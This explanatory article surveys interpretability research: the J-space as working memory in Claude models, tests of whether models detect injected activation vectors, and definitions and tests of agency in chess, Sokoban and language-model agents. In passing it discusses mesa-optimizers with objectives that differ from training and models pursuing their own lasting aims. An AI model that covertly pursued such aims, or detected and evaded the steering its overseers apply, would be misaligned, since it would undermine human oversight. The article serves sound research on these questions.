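Swapping the "spider" J-lens vector for the "ant" vector changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. J-lens vectors are directions that tend to make the model say a particular word, so the swap could simply have made Claude answer "ant". For Claude to answer 6, a later computation must have taken the ant as its input. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, this kind of swap produced the intended answer in 70 percent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54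 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The France swap is evidence that several computations use the same representation. One edit changed the answers to different questions, so the model cannot have been relying on a separate, unedited representation of the country for each question. The swaps worked poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because its working representation of them doesn't match the J-lens vectors.

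These experiments do not establish that the J-space is special, because another representation of the same concept might work just as well. The researchers therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude replied to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

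They asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space part or the remainder at the same magnitude. The J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. (The J-lens vectors themselves achieved 88 percent.)

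Setting the magnitudes equal favours the J-space part, because the remainder is normally almost four times as long. The J-space part has 6.5 percent of the variance, which gives it only about a quarter of the whole vector's length. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect at equal length, not at its usual length. In a related experiment, however, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength, so the choice of magnitude does not explain the whole difference.

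The J-space was also bound to do well at naming because of how the researchers constructed it. In a second comparison, they tested reasoning instead, using 90 prompts with an unstated middle step. They derived a probe for the middle concept and split it the same way.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
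| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 6% |

The J-space part had only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance but produced most of its effect on the answer. The last row helps explain the 28 percent. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the change from reaching the J-space, so later layers must have converted much of the remainder into J-space content before using it. This is good evidence that the model's reasoning on these prompts passes through the J-space.

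### What happens when researchers suppress the J-space?

In another set of experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They did not remove vectors for tokens the model was about to write, because that could just delete its answers. They tried three strengths of removal, which differed in how many layers were covered.

At the highest strength, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell from almost perfect to near zero. Claude also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. It could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could store the intermediate results in the text.

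The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. The results fit a division between producing an answer and choosing one almost as well. In many of the tasks where performance held up, the prompt contains the possible answers, while in most of the tasks where it dropped, the model has to produce the answer itself. Recalling a fact seems fairly automatic, yet Claude did badly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. The researchers also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks wouldn't need it whatever the experiments found. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will use it.

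An experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the text stays the same and only the task changes. Claude read passages with lines of a fixed width. When it had to continue a passage, it broke the line in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap changed the answer from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number, but it did not affect where the model broke the line. Across 11 passages, the model seems to have always had the count, but to have put it into the J-space only when it needed to report or reason about it.

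### What did other researchers make of it?

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. One of them, who audits Google's Gemini models, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) and, with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of Anthropic's work using Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but took no strong view on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

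In the replication, the experiments on naming a chosen item, holding a concept in mind and working across languages succeeded to varying degrees, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. The reviewer thought the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

Swapping a vector inside a model can change its answer without showing that the model used an unstated middle step. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might have a general direction for Frenchness, which gives "Paris" when combined with a direction for capitals and "France" when combined with one for countries. Swapping the "France" vector would change the answer in both cases, but only the first involves a middle step.

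In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle concept took effect at layers about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which supports the first explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle concept. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy for Qwen, but the results don't rule out the simpler explanation for that model.

The Hugging Face article describes a smaller check of the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller Google model with 34 layers. Given a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" as the top word in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything relevant. The check used only one prompt and included no interventions on the activations.

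Dehaene and Naccache were more enthusiastic, and consider the J-space strong evidence of global availability, with preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They have a stake in the result because they developed the version of the theory that inspired the experiments, but they also list several ways the J-space differs from a brain's workspace. Brains sustain the workspace's contents through loops that send signals from later areas back to earlier ones, whereas information only moves forward through the layers within one run of a transformer. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, which the J-space lacks.

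They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, the Anthropic team gave Claude inputs that mixed two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed gradually with the mixture, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network it switched sharply from one country to the other. The J-lens also begins to give sensible words at about that depth. But the sharp switch occurred in the whole activation, not only in its J-space part, so it may be a general property of the middle layers.

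The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026) argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. If researchers select representations because the model can report them, those representations will turn out to be reportable. This weakens the naming experiments as evidence of anything like conscious access. It weakens the claim about reasoning less, because selecting representations this way did not guarantee that replacing the one for "spider" with the one for "ant" would produce the number 6.

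In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey present a revised version of the lens, called the J++ lens. The original averages over all token positions equally, although some add a lot of noise. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the noisy clusters. It also adopts another variant's method of passing gradients back through the network, from the R-lens, and filters out irrelevant words. Like the original, it produces one matrix per layer.

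In their tests, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found intermediate steps more reliably with the J++ lens than with either earlier lens, though they describe this as work in progress. A better lens also gives somewhat different vectors, and therefore a different J-space. So the boundary between the J-space and the remainder depends partly on the lens, and a concept that the original lens missed may still belong to the model's working memory.

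### Is a shared workspace a controller?

The network appears to be good at distributing J-space content. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They also identified attention heads that copy J-lens vectors faithfully from one token position to others. Disabling the top 1 percent of these heads removed a third of the J-lens words at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14 percent for random heads. Disabling the top heads changed the model's next word at only 5 percent of positions.

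This doesn't show that the J-space directs the circuits that read it. The rail that holds order tickets in a restaurant kitchen would pass the same tests for widespread reading, swapping and suppression, even though it doesn't choose any of the orders. All the cooks read the tickets. If someone replaces a fish ticket with a lamb ticket, the cooks at the grill, the sauces and the vegetables all change what they do. If someone removes the tickets, the cooks can no longer prepare orders, but the dishwasher carries on as before.

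izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* (2026), draws a similar distinction. The transformer's layers do the processing, and the J-space is where information stays available between them.

The contents of the J-space control some answers, but a central director would also have to select which information enters the J-space, or determine which circuits act on it, across many kinds of task.

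The line-length experiment shows that something selects the contents of the J-space. Instructions also affect the selection. Telling Claude to think about a concept while it copied a sentence often brought the concept into the J-space. Telling it to ignore the concept had a much weaker effect, but the concept still appeared more often than when nobody had mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that selects the contents, and it need not be a single system. A question about line length might activate heads that fetch the count, and a question about language might activate different heads, without any system controlling both.

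Some J-space contents look more like decisions than facts. In one experiment, Claude read a history of choices between A and B that ended with A. The prompt then stated that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The J-lens gave words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two versions, the model's choices swapped too. This is evidence that the J-space can hold a strategy that later layers carry out. The experiment doesn't identify what selected the strategy, and a simple association between "sad" and "switch" would be enough to select it.

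Blank, Bhatia and the reviewer found a representation in Qwen that may start a process. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens lists when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line of verse with no sign that it came from a poem. Words such as "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers steered against the Chinese tokens, the model became less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised the nutritional value of eggs.

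The reviewer's best guess is that the tokens represent a decision to work out what kind of text the prompt is. If so, the J-space sometimes represents which procedure to run as well as the data for it. The reviewer presents this as preliminary because the researchers chose a handful of prompts in which the tokens were prominent, removing the tokens had little effect, and the steering may have disrupted the model in some other way.

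Another experiment tested something like the executive control that neuroscientists associate with the prefrontal cortex. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip to France. It then had to name either that concept or a different one from the same category. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing the concept's J-lens vector from the early workspace layers barely affected the first task, but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often in the second. So the early representation of "France" helps the model avoid saying "France". This is a form of control, but a circuit that uses the representation to suppress a particular word would explain it as well as a central supervisor would.

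The architecture also limits what a supervisor could do. A late layer can influence only the layers after it and the processing of later tokens, so it can't send a correction back to an earlier layer within the same run. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a deep network can imitate a limited number of loops by performing the steps in successive layers, and that the model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. A supervisor might therefore work over several tokens, but none of the workspace experiments tested for one.

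Researchers could look for a director by searching for components that affect which information enters the J-space across unrelated tasks. Disabling these components should make the model select the wrong information but leave it able to use information the researchers insert. The heads that copy J-lens vectors don't meet this description. The team chose them because they relay content accurately.

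### Can a model detect changes to its own activations?

A supervisor would also need to notice when something had gone wrong. Lindsey developed a test for one simple kind of self-monitoring in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, injects a concept as an ordinary steering vector in some trials and nothing in others, and asks whether the model notices anything.

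In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, which reported an injected thought and identified it. Some other models can do this too, but less often.

Claude reported the injection at the beginning of its reply, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. This matters because a model steered towards "bread" might start writing about bread, notice this in its own text and infer that someone had interfered. Lindsey concludes that the detection must happen in the activations. Apart from the detection and the name of the concept, the reply may still be made up.

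The test measures two abilities, which researchers need to score separately:

| Injected concept | Model's report | Detection | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | A thought about bread | Correct | Correct |
| Bread | A thought about the sea | Correct | Wrong |
| Bread | No thought | Missed | None |
| Nothing | A thought about the sea | False alarm | None |

Without the trials in the last row, a model that always reported a thought would appear to detect every injection.

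Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than detecting that a concept was injected. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely in general, so a model that has to name some concept may choose bread without having examined its own state. The same vector has no obvious connection to the idea that someone has injected a thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that this makes detection the strongest existing test of whether a model's report depends on the state it describes.

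However, a model might detect an injected concept without any direct access to its activations. If the concept makes the model predict text about bread, the model will assign low probability to the words in the prompt, and it could infer from this mismatch that something was wrong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examined this explanation in Qwen and Llama models and found evidence that separate mechanisms handle detection and naming. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened but then named the wrong concept, so they had some information about their own state, but too little to correct a specific error.

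Detection rates in these studies also depend on which replies are counted. Strong injections often make a model produce nonsense, and Lederman and Mahowald calculate detection rates only from the usable replies. They include an injection strength if at least 5 percent of replies are coherent at every layer. If, hypothetically, 10 of 100 replies were coherent and 5 of those reported a thought, the detection rate would be 50 percent, although only 5 of the 100 trials had produced a usable detection. Excluding nonsense is reasonable because a garbled reply is not evidence either way, but the rate then describes only the trials with coherent replies, not how often the model would notice an injection overall.

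*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in which the researchers injected a vector only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and removed it before the model wrote anything. This rules out the explanation that the vector pushes the model towards a particular reply while it is writing. Information about the injection could reach the reply only through the keys and values stored at those earlier positions, and the researchers conclude that the model can detect an injection in this way.

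Training can greatly improve both abilities. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5 percent accuracy and no false alarms. The models named 71.2 percent of concepts absent from the training. The training also made them worse at refusing requests, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise describes a tension between introspection and refusal in many current models. This suggests that models have more of the ability than they normally display. Alternatively, the training may have taught them a new skill, as one can train a probe to detect steering.

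Gurnee and colleagues connected the injection test to the J-space by adding a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while Claude read the question. Claude then named the injected concept in 54 percent of trials, but in only 9 percent when they disabled the heads that copy J-lens vectors. However, they had begun Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so Claude only had to name it. The result is evidence that the J-space carries the content of the report, but it does not show how the model detects an injection.

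They also looked for self-monitoring without an injection. When they told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence, the concept usually entered the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 percent of trials, and "damn" in 82 percent. In the base model, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

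Dehaene and Naccache regard this as similar to error monitoring in humans. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Comparing successful and failed trials would help test this, but Claude failed to suppress the thought in nearly all of them. Researchers would need an easier version of the task, in which Claude sometimes succeeds. If the words appeared mainly after failures, researchers could then remove them and see whether Claude became worse at suppressing the thought as it continued to copy. If it did, that would be evidence that Claude uses the words to correct itself.

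## What would show that part of a model is an agent?

A system can monitor itself without being an agent. A smoke alarm can check its own battery, but it doesn't choose actions based on their expected effect on a goal.

Researchers have never settled on one definition of an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". Under their weak notion, an agent acts on its own initiative and responds to its environment and to other agents. Their stronger notion adds knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations. Later definitions also differ on whether a researcher should look at a system's behaviour or at the computation that produces it.

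### Agency as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. We can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and the system's construction, which he called the physical stance. Or we can take the intentional stance, "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because it doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. But "it wants to win" is a useful description of a network that plays the board game Go, and is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

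Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation for a sequence of actions. A device follows fixed rules that link its inputs to its actions, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability that the agent explanations together assign to the observed actions, and *M*_d is the same for the device explanations.

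They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the calculation classified it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanations did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following simple rules. The calculation gave a triangle that moved at random an 8 percent probability of being an agent.

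MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured how goal-directed a system is. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. For a single decision between *n* options, it is

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *π*ᵦ(action) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *π*ᵦ is the probability of the system's actual action under the goal-based prediction. The number *β* sets how reliably the imagined system chooses the better option, so the measure can detect both incompetent and perfect agents.

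Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always goes the wrong way, because the measure counts consistent failure as equally unlikely to be an accident.

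The goal-directedness score depends on which goal the researchers test for. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, if the set of possible goals is broad enough. Finding that a language model is highly goal-directed towards the text it writes would therefore mean little. A more informative target would be something the text affects, such as whether the reader buys a product.

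### Agency as adaptation or search

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very effectively. It isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to explain their definition, which is that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

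They also use a mouse, this time on ice. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way three-quarters of the time. The cheese is in the same place, but choosing left now gives the better chance. A mouse that discovers this and starts choosing left is responding to the effects of its actions, and has not merely learned to go right.

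The mouse needs some way to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would adopt a different policy only if someone retrained them. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A language model's weights are also fixed while people use it, but a user can tell it in a prompt that its actions now have different effects. It could then adapt without retraining, so fixed weights don't rule out its being an agent.

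*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though its designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle, because the cap itself performs no search.

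Training a neural network is a search through possible weights. If the resulting network itself performs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and call the objective it uses its mesa-objective, which can differ from the training objective. In their example, a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

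### A thermostat and a route planner

A thermostat and a route planner show how much these definitions differ. The thermostat turns a heater on when the room is too cold. The route planner searches a map for the quickest way to a destination.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| A goal is the simplest description of its behaviour (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Yes |
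| A goal predicts its behaviour much better than chance (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes, for room temperature | Yes, for travel time |
| It would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the map includes the change |
| It searches for options that meet a stored objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Yes |

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would keep turning it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so it isn't an agent on its own. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat's MEG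 score might not change after the replacement, because the thermostat would be consistently wrong instead of consistently right.

If a bridge closes and the map shows it, the route planner chooses another road. But if drivers began to do the opposite of what it advised, its advice would stay the same. The planner adapts only to changes its map can represent, so the answer to Kenton and colleagues' question depends on which effects the researcher changes.

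The route planner is an agent in the sense used here, although its only goal ends once it has displayed a route. Finding such an agent inside a language model would be an important result, but it would not show that the model had lasting aims of its own.

### Why does behaviour not locate an agent?

A printed book of routes could give the same answers as the route planner without comparing any routes. Their answers would differ after a road closed, unless the book were much larger and listed routes for every possible closure. A limited set of behavioural tests can't rule out such a book, though for a complicated task it would have to be impossibly large.

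Even when a system's behaviour makes it fairly clear that it is pursuing a goal, the behaviour may not show which part of the system holds the goal. Suppose a delivery firm's vans always reach customers by the quickest route. The drivers or a dispatcher might be choosing the roads, or software might be sending instructions to both. Someone who only watches the vans can't tell which, but they could test the software's role by changing its destination, leaving the drivers' paperwork alone, and seeing which way the vans go.

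The behavioural measures leave the researcher to choose which part of the model to test. Orseau and colleagues begin with a clearly identified system that has inputs and outputs. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are goals. A researcher could in principle apply it to variables inside a network, but would first have to choose the variables and find a way to change how they depend on one another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could reveal which variables it is goal-directed towards, and that this knowledge would hold up better in unfamiliar situations than a behavioural score.

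On an internal account, an agent needs a representation of its goal, a representation of what different actions would lead to, and a process that uses both to choose. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) says that a goal controls rational behaviour, whereas a habit may not be rational and a desire may not affect behaviour. Goals also combine with new knowledge about the world. For example, a courier who represents the customer's address can combine it with news that the usual road is closed and take another, whereas a courier who turns left at the church out of habit will still head for the closed road.

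The rhyme experiments with Claude found a representation of a target word but did not show that the model compares alternative lines. Better evidence of such comparisons comes from networks that play games.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program, so any look-ahead had to happen in the network's activations. The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it represents about a particular square.

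"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent something about h4 before any piece has moved.

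The researchers made a small change to each position that affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest reduction from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, averaged 0.55.

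They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting one of its attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so the intervention is very specific.

Other heads follow how particular pieces move. Some "rook heads", for instance, attend to squares that a rook could reach. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook would move to. They ran the same test for other pieces, using the heads that matched each piece. This reduced the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads that didn't match the piece making the third move had little effect. This is good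 evidence that Leela uses the consequences of a future move.

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

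But look-ahead inside a network doesn't always determine its choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela had the right solution but the final output was a different move. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working normally. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning even rated the position after the correct move higher.

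Most of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The network had computed the better move, but its learned preference for safer play made it output another. So a researcher who finds a search inside a model still has to show that the search's result controls what the model does.

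These experiments give evidence that Leela represents consequences and sometimes acts on them. They give less evidence that it has a goal. Steering against caution changed how Leela weighed safety against attack, but nobody in these studies gave it a different aim, such as losing as quickly as possible, to test whether its look-ahead would serve that aim instead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers had not given it a model of how the game works or a planning program. The network is recurrent and can process its internal state repeatedly before each move.

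Bush and colleagues say a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They used linear probes to look for plans. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They did much better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

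To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the results with those for vectors from randomly initialised probes.

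| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between attempts. This makes the 56.2 percent success rate for moving a box by changing the first layer less impressive than it first appears. The results for the third layer are much more convincing. The researchers had specified only the start of the long route, so the network must have worked out the rest.

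The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. In one, it starts to form an obvious but blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one that works. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later actions better, as they should if it was using the time to refine its plan. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as it developed the plan representations.

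In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how such an evaluation could work. They partly reverse-engineered a recurrent Sokoban network and found weights that encode how each action changes a position. These weights extend possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take its place.

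Of the networks discussed here, the Sokoban networks come closest to Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer. Training produced a process that constructs routes, rejects blocked ones and controls the network's moves. It is less clear whether the networks represent the objective separately from the routes. Bush and colleagues changed the path their network took but not the targets it reached.

Researchers have taken some of the same steps with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model that acts in a controlled environment. The probes recovered the model's position, the location of its goal and sequences of several planned actions. To show that the model uses this information to choose its actions, researchers would have to change the goal location represented inside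 the model and see whether it moves toward the new one.

### Which part would be the agent?

Suppose an assistant built on a language model spends a week looking for hotel rooms for a traveller and keeps choosing cheap ones. If something here has the goal of saving money, there are four candidates.

The agent could be the whole network. Training might have given the model a general preference for low prices, which would affect its choices for every user and in every role. If the model also searched for ways to satisfy this preference, it would be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for the entire network and warn against imagining "some emergent subagent" inside it.

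A subnetwork could also pursue low prices while the rest of the model tried to find the comfortable room that the traveller requested. Its components would need to represent what different choices would cost and select actions accordingly. A simple bias toward cheap hotels would not be enough. Removing these components should end the pursuit of low prices but leave the model able to compare prices when asked. Because many components take part in several computations, the subnetwork may have no clear boundary. Neither the chess nor the Sokoban experiments isolated such a subnetwork.

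The goal could also belong to a character in the text. If the traveller asked the model to reply as a thrifty grandmother, it would choose cheap rooms for as long as it played her. If the traveller then added an extravagant grandson to the conversation, the same network would choose expensive rooms for him. The network would have to represent both characters' goals, but this wouldn't show that it had either goal itself. Researchers have found internal directions for character traits, but this doesn't settle whether such a persona is an agent.

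The last candidate is the model together with its tools and memory. The harness might store the instruction "spend less than £100 a night" in a file and insert it into every prompt. Deleting the file would then end the search for cheap rooms without changing the model's weights.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that LLM agents are hard to study with the usual methods. The context and the environment change after each action, so there is no fixed clean run to patch activations from. A failure may also start several steps before it becomes visible, and part of its cause may be outside the model, such as an updated website.

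Aghzal and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that navigated websites. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions, the model tried to use something not on the list of available actions, often a search box that fitted its strategy but didn't exist. The researchers tried many combinations of strengthening attention heads and weakening MLPs. The best combination corrected 8.9 percent of these errors but spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid actions. They concluded that the computation is spread over many components. This is plausible, but another kind of intervention might have done better, and they tested only one fairly small model.

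More than one candidate may be an agent at the same time. A company can pursue one goal while its employees pursue others, and a system containing a language model could be similar. Anyone who claims to have found "an agent in the model" should therefore specify which candidate they mean.

### Five tests

The following list of tests combines the definitions above, the game experiments and the usual checks on causal claims about a network. No single source proposes the whole list.

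1. There is a goal variable that researchers can edit. In the hotel example, they would find the internal state for "low price" and replace it with one for "close to the station", without changing the prompt. The edit should specify only the end. If the model then chooses a hotel near the station that the researchers never mentioned, it has found the means itself.

2. The means adapt to the goal. If the prompt adds that the nearest hotel is across a river with no bridge, the edited model should choose a different one. Blocking its representation of these consequences should stop it from adapting, as blocking the piece-movement heads did in Leela.

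3. The goal transfers across tasks. The same edit should also make the model prefer a restaurant or a dentist near the station. If it works only for lists of hotels, the researchers have probably changed a rule for one task.

4. The goal persists. The model should return to it after an interruption and pursue it over many steps. Researchers should also remove stored notes and earlier parts of the conversation to find out what preserves the goal. If the model stops pursuing the goal once a note is gone, the goal depended at least partly on the system's memory.

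5. Simpler explanations fail. The edit might only make the word "station" more likely, so the list should include a "Station Hotel" that is ten miles from any station. Random edits of the same size should not redirect the model. The tests should also include situations in which the goal and a habit recommend different actions, like the maze with blue doors.

The first two tests follow most closely from the definition of an agent. A route planner could pass both while failing the tests of transfer and persistence, which measure how broad and lasting a goal is. Those properties matter a great deal to anyone worried that a model might pursue its own aims across many conversations.

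The Sokoban networks do best on the second test. Bush and colleagues' network formed sensible plans on boards with extra boxes and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared. But their interventions do not test persistence, because the researchers re-added the "never" vectors at every step. They also edited routes, not objectives, so the first test is still unresolved.

A model could fail the first test and still be an agent. Its goal might be represented in several places, so that editing one has no effect. Or the model might have no single goal variable, only many learned rules that together produce goal-directed behaviour in most situations. Failure would make it less likely that the model is an agent, but wouldn't rule it out. It would be stronger evidence if the same method had already found a known goal in another model.

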